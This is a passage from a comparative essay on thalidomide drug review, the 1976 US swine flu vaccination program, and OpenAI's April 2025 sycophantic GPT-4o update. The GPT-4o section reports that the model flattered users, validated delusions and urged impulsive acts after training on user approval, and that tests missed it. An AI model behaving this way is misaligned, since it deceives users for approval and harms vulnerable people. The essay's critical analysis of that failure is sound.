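The application ran to four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book, and three people read it. Lee Geismar, the chemist, knew German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original reports. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, thought the animal studies looked good but questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. Kelsey reviewed the human trials. Merrell claimed to have tested the drug on 1,589 patients but often left out their ages, their doses or how long they had taken it. One doctor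 mentioned rashes, vomiting and convulsions among 45 patients without giving their doses. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to science.

None of this showed that thalidomide was dangerous. Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete and asked for better studies. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found inadequate, and then submitted the application again. The company was in a hurry because sedatives sold best at Christmas. It had already printed brochures and had enough raw material for 15 million pills.

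Kelsey came across Florence's letter in late January or early February 1961, after a postal delay. Nerve damage was a strange effect for a simple sleeping pill, and she wrote to Merrell for an explanation. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for the company, had already seen the letter but had not mentioned it in his calls to her. He traveled to Europe and reported that the damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey asked him to question the American doctors who were testing the drug, and several cases of nerve damage turned up.

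In April the company argued that thalidomide was at least safer than barbiturates, because people could not easily kill themselves with it. Kelsey saw some truth in this, but did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug. On May 25 she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it openly. Murray thought the letter slightly libelous.

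The nerve damage also made Kelsey think about pregnancy. A few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months without the mature liver and kidneys that help an adult get rid of a drug. Other drugs had recently turned out to harm newborns, and several of her colleagues were working on guidelines. So she asked Merrell what was known about thalidomide's effects in pregnancy.

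Merrell had one study, of women who took thalidomide late in pregnancy to help them sleep. The company did not want to do another, and offered instead to print a warning that pregnant women should not take the drug because its effects were unknown. The FDA had accepted such warnings for other drugs, so it might eventually have accepted this one. The warning would have protected some women, but the damage begins about two weeks after a missed period, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant.

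Murray and his colleagues kept telephoning and visiting. They complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was petty and unreasonable, but her superiors supported her. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA. Many of them thought the agency was being obstructive, until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and they realized there was no data to show whether it was. Murray argued that with so many people using the drug, any problem would already be known. By then, European doctors were puzzling over the deformed babies but had not yet linked the deformities to the drug.

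On November 30, 1961, Murray called to say that the German company was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. Her objections had been, in her words, "on theoretical grounds", since she had no evidence of harm to a fetus, only a lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Requiring companies to submit evidence would not have been enough without a reviewer who examined it closely. Merrell also applied in Canada, which approved thalidomide in late November 1960, less than three months after receiving the application. Canadian children were among the victims. An easygoing American reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Kelsey also had some luck, including a chemist who read German and a workload light enough for her to study the file properly.

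### The tablets that reached patients anyway

The FDA could stop Merrell from selling thalidomide but had almost no control over trials. The 1938 law let companies distribute a new drug for testing and did not specify how testing should be supervised. Merrell distributed 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to introduce them to a product it expected to sell. Its sales representatives told the doctors that approval was close and that they need not keep many records, so most of them were not really testing the drug.

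In Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*, FDA historian John Swann estimates that more than 1,200 doctors and 15,000 to 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant, received thalidomide. Many patients did not know that the drug was unapproved.

Kelsey did not know most of this. She had asked Merrell for a list of its investigators and received thirty or forty names. Merrell sent its first warning, in December 1961, only to a similarly limited group. The other doctors did not hear from the company until March. In April the FDA demanded the full list and discovered how many doctors had the drug. Merrell reported that it had completed its recall on July 20, 1962, almost eight months after the news from Germany.

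The FDA then sent inspectors to the doctors and found 17 deformed children. It attributed about ten cases to Merrell's tablets. In the others, the mother had obtained the drug abroad, which no American reviewer could have prevented.

The true number is probably higher. Kelsey did not claim that 17 was complete. Doctors had handed out tablets without recording who took them, some parents did not want to talk about it, and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths. According to Ruthenberg's later account, Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician who tested thalidomide for Merrell, delivered more than a dozen babies who had typical malformations or were stillborn. If the drug caused all of these, his patients alone account for more cases than the FDA attributed to the whole trial program. Even with these cases added, the United States would still have far fewer victims than West Germany.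 Swann thinks the American total could have reached thousands if the FDA had not insisted on proof.

### East Germany's expert committee

In East Germany, the Central Expert Committee on drugs reviewed drugs before patients could get them. According to Retzar's *Documentation and assessment of adverse drug reactions* (2013), a 1949 directive gave the committee official status. Its clinicians, pharmacologists, pharmacists and people from industry advised the Ministry of Health on which drugs to register and which to remove. A medical review, *Thalidomid-Embryopathie 60 Jahre* (2022), confirms that East Germany did not market thalidomide.

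The committee usually gets the credit for East Germany's escape, but its reasons are uncertain. It may have examined the evidence and found it as weak as Kelsey did. The government may also have had little interest in spending scarce Western currency on a West German sleeping pill, and the industry members had no stake in approving it. The escape is therefore weak evidence that East German experts judged drugs better than others did. It more strongly supports the value of the default, which kept a drug off the market if it did not interest the ministry.

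East Germany was much less prepared to notice a drug's harm after approving it. Doctors were not asked to report side effects to a central institute until 1969, and they remained reluctant even after the state made reporting compulsory in 1981. The government often relied on other countries' experience to decide which drugs to withdraw. If the committee had approved thalidomide in 1958, East German doctors would probably have been no quicker than West German ones to discover the harm it caused.

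East Germany was also the only one-party state of the four. Central authority had made the Chinese famine worse, but here it let one ministry keep a product away from everyone. West Germans were free to refuse thalidomide, but that freedom was of little use because they had no way of knowing what was wrong with it.

### When the makers stopped being sincere

Grünenthal's early confidence looks sincere, if careless, since employees gave the drug to their own families. By April 1960, the company knew of one kind of harm. In an internal note dated April 14, Heinrich Mückter, who had helped write the paper on the mice, said that reports of side effects were increasing and that some doctors and pharmacists wanted the drug put on prescription. He wrote that the company must do everything it could to avoid this because it earned so much from over-the-counter sales. Contergan accounted for almost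 half the company's turnover that year. The company applied for prescription status only about a year later, and German journals published the first papers on nerve damage in May 1961.

There is no comparable evidence that the company knew about the birth defects before Lenz called in November 1961. Even then, Mückter was reluctant to admit that he had heard of any adverse effects, which Ruthenberg calls a plain lie. The company knowingly accepted the nerve damage from the spring of 1960, while the injuries to babies were still part of a sincere error. But nerve damage was the clue that led Kelsey to ask about the fetus, so by playing it down, the company made it less likely that anyone in Germany would ask the same question.

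German prosecutors charged Grünenthal managers in 1967. The trial opened in May 1968 and turned into a long dispute between expert witnesses. It ended in December 1970 without a verdict, so no court settled what the managers had known.

Merrell's record is mixed. The FDA investigated the company for negligence in failing to report the nerve damage but could not establish it. Murray may have believed what he said about the drug's safety. But Merrell's medical director wrote the study of women in late pregnancy that appeared under Nulsen's name in 1961, and the study misrepresented some important facts. It covered mainly the last three months of pregnancy, after the limbs have formed, although Nulsen must also have given the drug to women earlier in pregnancy. An honest study of all his patients might have made him and Merrell the first to discover the danger.

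### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten American drug law for years. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page, and opposition to the changes collapsed. Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments later that year. They ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. They also required evidence that a drug was effective, in addition to evidence that it was safe. The effectiveness rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep, and the extra proof it requires has delayed useful drugs.

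The rules on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its chemical and animal data before giving a drug to anyone. It also had to name the doctors taking part, describe what they would do and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to keep proper records and get their patients' consent. Senator Jacob Javits added the consent requirement at the last minute.

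West Germany took longer. Its parliament replaced the 1961 law in 1976, and companies have needed a license for each new drug since 1978.

The American rules did not work perfectly at first. Some years after thalidomide, companies distributed another experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, to many doctors with too little supervision, and the FDA again learned afterward who had received it.

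## The 1976 swine flu vaccination program in the United States

Between October 1 and December 16, 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million civilians against an influenza epidemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have given a few hundred of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze and occasionally kill. A doctor reported the first suspicious case about seven weeks into the program, and officials suspended vaccinations about four weeks later. Thalidomide, by contrast, was on sale in West Germany for four years before anyone connected it with birth defects.

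### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, filled with new recruits in January 1976, and many of them soon had fevers and coughs. Most of the influenza samples contained the Victoria strain, which was then common around the world. But the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, identified swine flu in five soldiers, one of whom had died. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) count 13 soldiers whom the virus killed or put in the hospital. They estimate from blood tests that the virus infected about 230 recruits, or 142 on a stricter count. The nine patients whom investigators interviewed had not been near pigs for six months, so the virus must have passed from person to person.

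The swine flu virus then disappeared. Army doctors tested 39 recruits who arrived in late February and tested them again five weeks later, and none had caught it. Health officials documented 301 influenza infections outside the base that winter, all of them from the Victoria strain.

Experts still had grounds for concern. The virus's surface proteins differed from those of circulating strains, so few people under 50 had antibodies against it. Pandemics had followed such changes in 1957 and 1968. Richard Krause, a senior federal health official in 1976, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that scientists also believed the virus descended from the one behind the 1918 pandemic, because survivors of 1918 had antibodies to it. The 1918 pandemic caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, many of them among healthy young adults, according to *Pandemic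 Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

On February 13 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next was due soon. He based this on only three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. A later review of 250 years of history found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

### How a small chance became a national program

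The CDC's advisory committee on immunization met on March 10. Its members were formally independent, but David Sencer, the CDC's director, nominated them and ran their meetings. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the following administration's health secretary, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%. They did not tell one another these figures, which they regarded as hunches, not science. Nobody at the meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the 1918 virus, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, by Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory.

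Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum for his superiors that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned the link with 1918. On March 15 David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be severe. Neustadt and Fineberg point out how much difference that makes. If the chance of spread was 2%, and the chance that a spreading virus would be as deadly as in 1918 was also 2%, then

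Chance of another 1918 = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

With a 20% chance of spread, it would be 1 in 250. Better arithmetic might not have changed Mathews's mind, because he thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of 2 or 5% had been too low to act on. But nobody gave him or President Gerald Ford a number. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told them the probability was unknown.

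Several of the experts also wanted the program for other reasons. Kilbourne and Cooper hoped it would show the public the value of preventive medicine. Cooper told Congress he wanted to reach 95% of Americans, or about 200 million people, although some CDC specialists had never imagined vaccinating more than 150 million.

### One decision instead of two

Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's Victoria vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters, which would have kept them from making more vaccine for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to order a swine flu vaccine. It could have decided later whether to vaccinate anyone, since the first doses would not be ready until summer. Sencer's memorandum nevertheless combined manufacture and mass vaccination in a single "go or no go" decision.

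At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, tried to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to people. He asked what evidence, about the disease or about the group's own preparations, would lead the group to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. A reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered. Alexander accepted that the country should make the vaccine but thought doctors should be very reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million people unless swine flu appeared again.

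Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the first samples to the CDC, agreed with him and said so on national television in April. A senior colleague who shared many of his doubts told him it was time to close ranks. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford when he announced the program, also endorsed stockpiling. He wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two.

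Sencer replied that this would be too slow. People needed two weeks to develop immunity after an injection, air travelers could spread the virus across the country in that time, and a national campaign would take two or three months. He also had to consider how the public would judge stockpiling. Two fellow officials had asked him to imagine the reaction if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

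Ford did not hear this argument before he decided. He met a group of experts on March 24, but the officials who drew up the guest list left Alexander off it. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. Nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who had private doubts, but apparently no one came. Several guests believed he had already decided and was using them for show, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that "if you've got unanimity, you'd better go with it." Meanwhile, CDC staff were telling a CBS reporter in confidence that the program was unjustified.

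This was a form of suppressed dissent, even though Alexander, Goldfield and Sabin all criticized the plan in public. The president took silence for agreement, and once he had publicly committed to the plan, the officials below him treated further objections as disloyal.

Because nobody had answered Alexander's question, the officials had not agreed on what would make them reconsider. By July five months had passed without another outbreak anywhere in the world, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, and Ford decided to continue. If Cooper had told Ford in March that the probability was 10%, he would have had to revise that figure by July, but he could keep calling it unknown whatever the evidence.

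### The delay

Sencer had hoped to begin vaccinating in July, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without coverage. In early August an unexplained illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for a few days it looked as if it might be swine flu. Congress quickly passed a law that directed all claims to the federal government. Injections began on October 1, almost entirely for adults, because trials had shown that children needed two doses, and there was not enough suitable vaccine.

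The insurers were worried about open-ended legal costs and had no special knowledge of the vaccine's risks. But by holding up the program, they probably reduced the number of people vaccinated before anyone discovered the vaccine's side effect.

State and local health departments also slowed the program down. The federal government had decided for the whole country but could not force anyone to take part. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while other places vaccinated 10% or less. Officials in New York City and a few other places accepted the federal money, drew up plans and waited for signs of a pandemic, which amounted to stockpiling.

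### How doctors found a risk of 1 in 105,000

On October 11 three people over 70, all with heart disease, died shortly after getting their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC replied that of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies, 10 to 12 die on any given day. The Pittsburgh deaths were almost certainly a coincidence, but with so many deaths expected anyway, it would have been hard to detect if the vaccine had caused one fatal heart attack per 100,000 people.

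Guillain-Barré syndrome is much rarer. Neustadt and Fineberg cite an estimate of about 5,000 American cases a year, which works out to about 18 a week among 40 million people. Anyone counting cases would notice a few hundred extra over two or three months.

The CDC had prepared to count complications from the vaccine. Michael Hattwick, who ran its surveillance center, had a computer, a staff on duty around the clock and reports coming in from across the country. He expected some neurological complications, and thought Guillain-Barré was one of the three most likely. But nobody had planned what to do if he found any, and Ford had heard nothing about serious side effects before he approved the program.

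The first alarm came from Minnesota, which had vaccinated nearly two-thirds of its eligible adults. In the third week of November, a doctor there reported that a patient had become paralyzed after vaccination, a possible side effect the doctor had just learned about from a training tape. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's program, called the CDC, where a surveillance physician showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the same complication. Within a week he had three more cases, one of them fatal. When he called again, the CDC was just hearing of three cases in Alabama, and the next day it learned of one in New Jersey.

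CDC staff then surveyed neurologists in eleven states, who would see most patients with the syndrome, and compared the rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. By mid-January they estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely. For vaccinated people, the risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. If the first figure includes cases that would have occurred without vaccination, the excess risk was about 0.9 per 100,000.

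The comparison had a weakness because doctors who had heard about the problem might have looked harder for it in vaccinated patients, as Sencer and Millar (2006) acknowledge in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Epidemiologists argued about this, but most concluded that the excess appeared to be real.

Officials suspended the program before they had a final estimate of the risk. Only one person that fall, in Missouri, had caught swine flu without a clear link to pigs, so there was almost no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent. A consent form also could not honestly state a risk that nobody had yet measured. On December 16 Sencer telephoned Cooper, who was having lunch at the White House. Cooper and two colleagues walked down the hall to Ford, who agreed to stop, and Cooper announced the suspension that afternoon. Ford had been told nothing earlier in the year that would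 justify changing course, and he was convinced within a few minutes once he was given a reason.

### How many more cases?

At the CDC's estimated rates, the number of cases depends on how many people the program reached.

| People vaccinated | Cases of Guillain-Barré | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million (actual) | 380 | 20 |
| 146 million (all the vaccine due by mid-January) | 1,390 | 73 |
| 200 million (Cooper's target) | 1,900 | 100 |

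Reaching the target would therefore have meant about 1,500 more cases and 80 more deaths. The last row is the least certain, because it is based on the assumption that children would have faced the same risk as adults.

The suspension itself prevented far fewer cases. Weekly vaccinations had peaked at 6.4 million in November and fallen to 2.3 million by the second week of December. Another month at that pace would have added about 95 cases and 5 deaths. Most of the difference between 380 cases and 1,900 came from the late start, the shortage of vaccine for children and the many adults who never came to be vaccinated.

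### Was the decision reasonable?

Sencer and Millar, who both ran the program, argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little. They put the program's direct cost at $137 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination as the best use of the available science in an unprecedented situation.

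A rough calculation supports them, at least for March. The mild pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. A 2% chance of another like it means 1,200 expected deaths, against about 100 from vaccinating 200 million people. With a perfect vaccine, the program would have been worth its risks as long as the chance of such a pandemic was at least about 1 in 600. Nobody could have done this calculation in March, because the risk of Guillain-Barré was unknown, but it shows that acting on a small probability was not foolish. If the officials had understood the odds, preparing for a pandemic that never came would have been bad luck rather than an error.

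But the calculation compares vaccination with doing nothing, not with Alexander's proposal to stockpile the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have stockpiled it until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That would have kept most of the protection and exposed nobody to the vaccine in a year without swine flu. On this view, officials erred by treating mass vaccination as urgent when only manufacture was, and the error persisted because the program's design gave them no occasion to revise their estimate.

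Whether a stockpile would have worked depends on how fast the country could have used it. In its best week the program vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace 146 million doses would have taken 23 weeks. This makes Sencer's fear look justified, but it also means his own program would have been too late for a pandemic that arrived in the fall. Skeptical state officials claimed they could have vaccinated everyone within six weeks to two months in a real emergency, when people would have been eager to come, but nobody tested this. Britain had the same evidence, and it offered the vaccine to high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile.

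### The cost in trust

In August 1976 a Gallup poll found that 93% of Americans had heard of the program and 53% intended to be vaccinated. Polls showed the share intending to be vaccinated drifting downward after the Pittsburgh deaths, which the vaccine had not caused. Neustadt and Fineberg guessed that the lasting effect on the general public was small but admitted that nobody had good information about it.

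They found clearer damage among journalists and politicians. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press considered above suspicion, and it had lost that standing. Sencer lost his post in February 1977, partly because the new administration thought the affair had made him less effective. When the government proposed a much smaller influenza program for high-risk people a year later, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu."

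## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI ended its error in five days, compared with eleven weeks for the swine flu program. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and by the following Tuesday it had restored the previous version. The new version was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear, whether or not it was true or good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two published accounts, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million, about twelve times the number who received the swine flu vaccine.

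Sycophancy includes more than flattery. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says a sycophantic model exploits quirks in how people judge answers instead of giving better ones.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Engineers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then train it on examples of good replies. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The engineers choose how much each signal counts.

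Users' ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like praise and agreement, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a helpful reply from a flattering one.

An invented example shows how a change in weighting can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. Approval counts for 25% of the total at first, and the engineers then make two changes that each raise its share by 10 percentage points.

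| Weight of user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (before) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 35% (one change) | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 45% (both changes) | 6.2 | 6.8 |

With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

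OpenAI believes that something similar happened in April. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

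### What the tests measured

OpenAI put the update through four main kinds of test.

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared questions about math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could get harmful help, but also answers about suicide and health | Good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
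| Hands-on expert testing | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests specifically tracked it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

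The engineers had made many candidate versions and sent the best few to the A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the replies of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The product team had come to treat the rate of return as an important measure of success. But in a 981-person study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had begun the previous fall, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but the finding was a reason to doubt that returning often meant users were doing well.

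The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clearly the team said so. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, the company had identified the specific fault before the launch.

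The managers who made the decision knew that some testers were uneasy, and there is no sign that anyone punished the testers, so their dissent was not fully suppressed. The managers weighed a few people's impressions against good test scores and favorable user metrics, and chose to launch. The burden of proof fell on the testers, who had no rule like the one that let Frances Kelsey hold up thalidomide.

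Distorted feedback was the more serious problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user ratings, then judged it in an A/B test largely by whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both, so the training and the test had correlated errors. The expert testers, who judged replies against the Model Spec, provided the only check that did not depend on pleasing the user.

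### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

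By Sunday the company had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI took about three days to notice the fault and two to act, and it needed almost no time to convince anyone of it. Centralized authority helped at this stage because one company could replace the model for everybody, but it had also let the company expose everybody to the fault within two days. Users could have switched to another chatbot, but they could not keep the old version.

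The fault was also easy to see. People who ask a joke question notice an absurdly kind answer, though people who already believe they have made a great discovery have less reason to complain about praise. A milder version of the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer, as seems to have happened with the version OpenAI restored.

### The sycophancy that remained

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March. After the withdrawal, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

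In March, Altman and other leaders had begun receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked his staff to look into it. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations. Feedback about the most vulnerable users was therefore slow as well as distorted.

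GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. OpenAI took five days to correct HH but at least four months to correct the broader problem. The launch of HH looks like a sincere error, though commercial motives made it easier to believe the good figures. But when OpenAI restored the March version, it knew that this version was somewhat sycophantic too, so it was partly accepting a known risk. How well it understood that risk is disputed. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested an earlier model's replies on suicide and eating disorders.

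Nobody has measured how much harm HH did in its few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, but they do not link these cases to HH. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 people among 500 million users. Most may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, but the figure roughly indicates how many vulnerable people a single update can reach.

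### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

Removing the whole model was much harder than removing one update. OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but some users objected so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to it. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

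The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after its first attempt. By then it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that share was low partly because free users could not choose it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of weekly users in 2025 at 800 million, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own versions as the date approached. OpenAI continued to offer the model to outside developers.

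OpenAI was technically able to retire GPT-4o in August, but some users had come to depend on the model, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. Users had used HH for only a few days, and many wanted it gone, but some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year.

### The lawsuits

The suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT's behavior over many months, so they offer little evidence about the April update in particular. In the best-known suit, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. He had started talking to it about suicide in March, before HH was publicly released. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken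 its terms of use. The company did acknowledge that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that in May 2024 the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before Google (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, 2026).

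The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, claim that GPT-4o coached her to stop taking her seizure medication in early 2026. She died on February 12, the day before OpenAI retired the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* stresses that the allegations are unproven and contested. If they are true, her death was one consequence of OpenAI's decision to bring the model back, which delayed its retirement by six months.

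California's courts had put 12 of the suits under one judge by June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and there were 33 by December 1. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

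In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut to continue, ruling only that it could run alongside a state case about the same deaths. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight others followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent.

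OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that it launched the update despite some testers' unease. None of these rulings settled whether ChatGPT caused a death. That will be hard to prove in any single case, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

### Did OpenAI change its release process?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early and publish each update's known limitations. The first promise matters most because it would have required the company to take the objections to HH more seriously, although the company would still be judging its own product.

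In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI began to search conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, which gave it information it had lacked in the spring.

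A better model is only indirect evidence of a better process. The real test of the process would be another version that users liked and testers distrusted, as happened with HH, and the commercial pressure to release such a version remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

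## Which conditions recur across the cases, and which are causes

Five of the ten errors in the table below became catastrophes: the Chinese famine, the Aral Sea, the Bangladeshi wells, and thalidomide in West Germany and in Britain. Some entries are judgments. For instance, the American government ordered swine flu vaccine for the whole country, but anyone could decline the injection, so its authority counts as partial.

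| Case | Centralized authority | Suppressed dissent | Feedback | Irreversibility and scale | Correction time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine | Yes | Yes, by punishment | Distorted | Policies reversible; whole country | 2 to 3 years | 16.5 to 45 million deaths |
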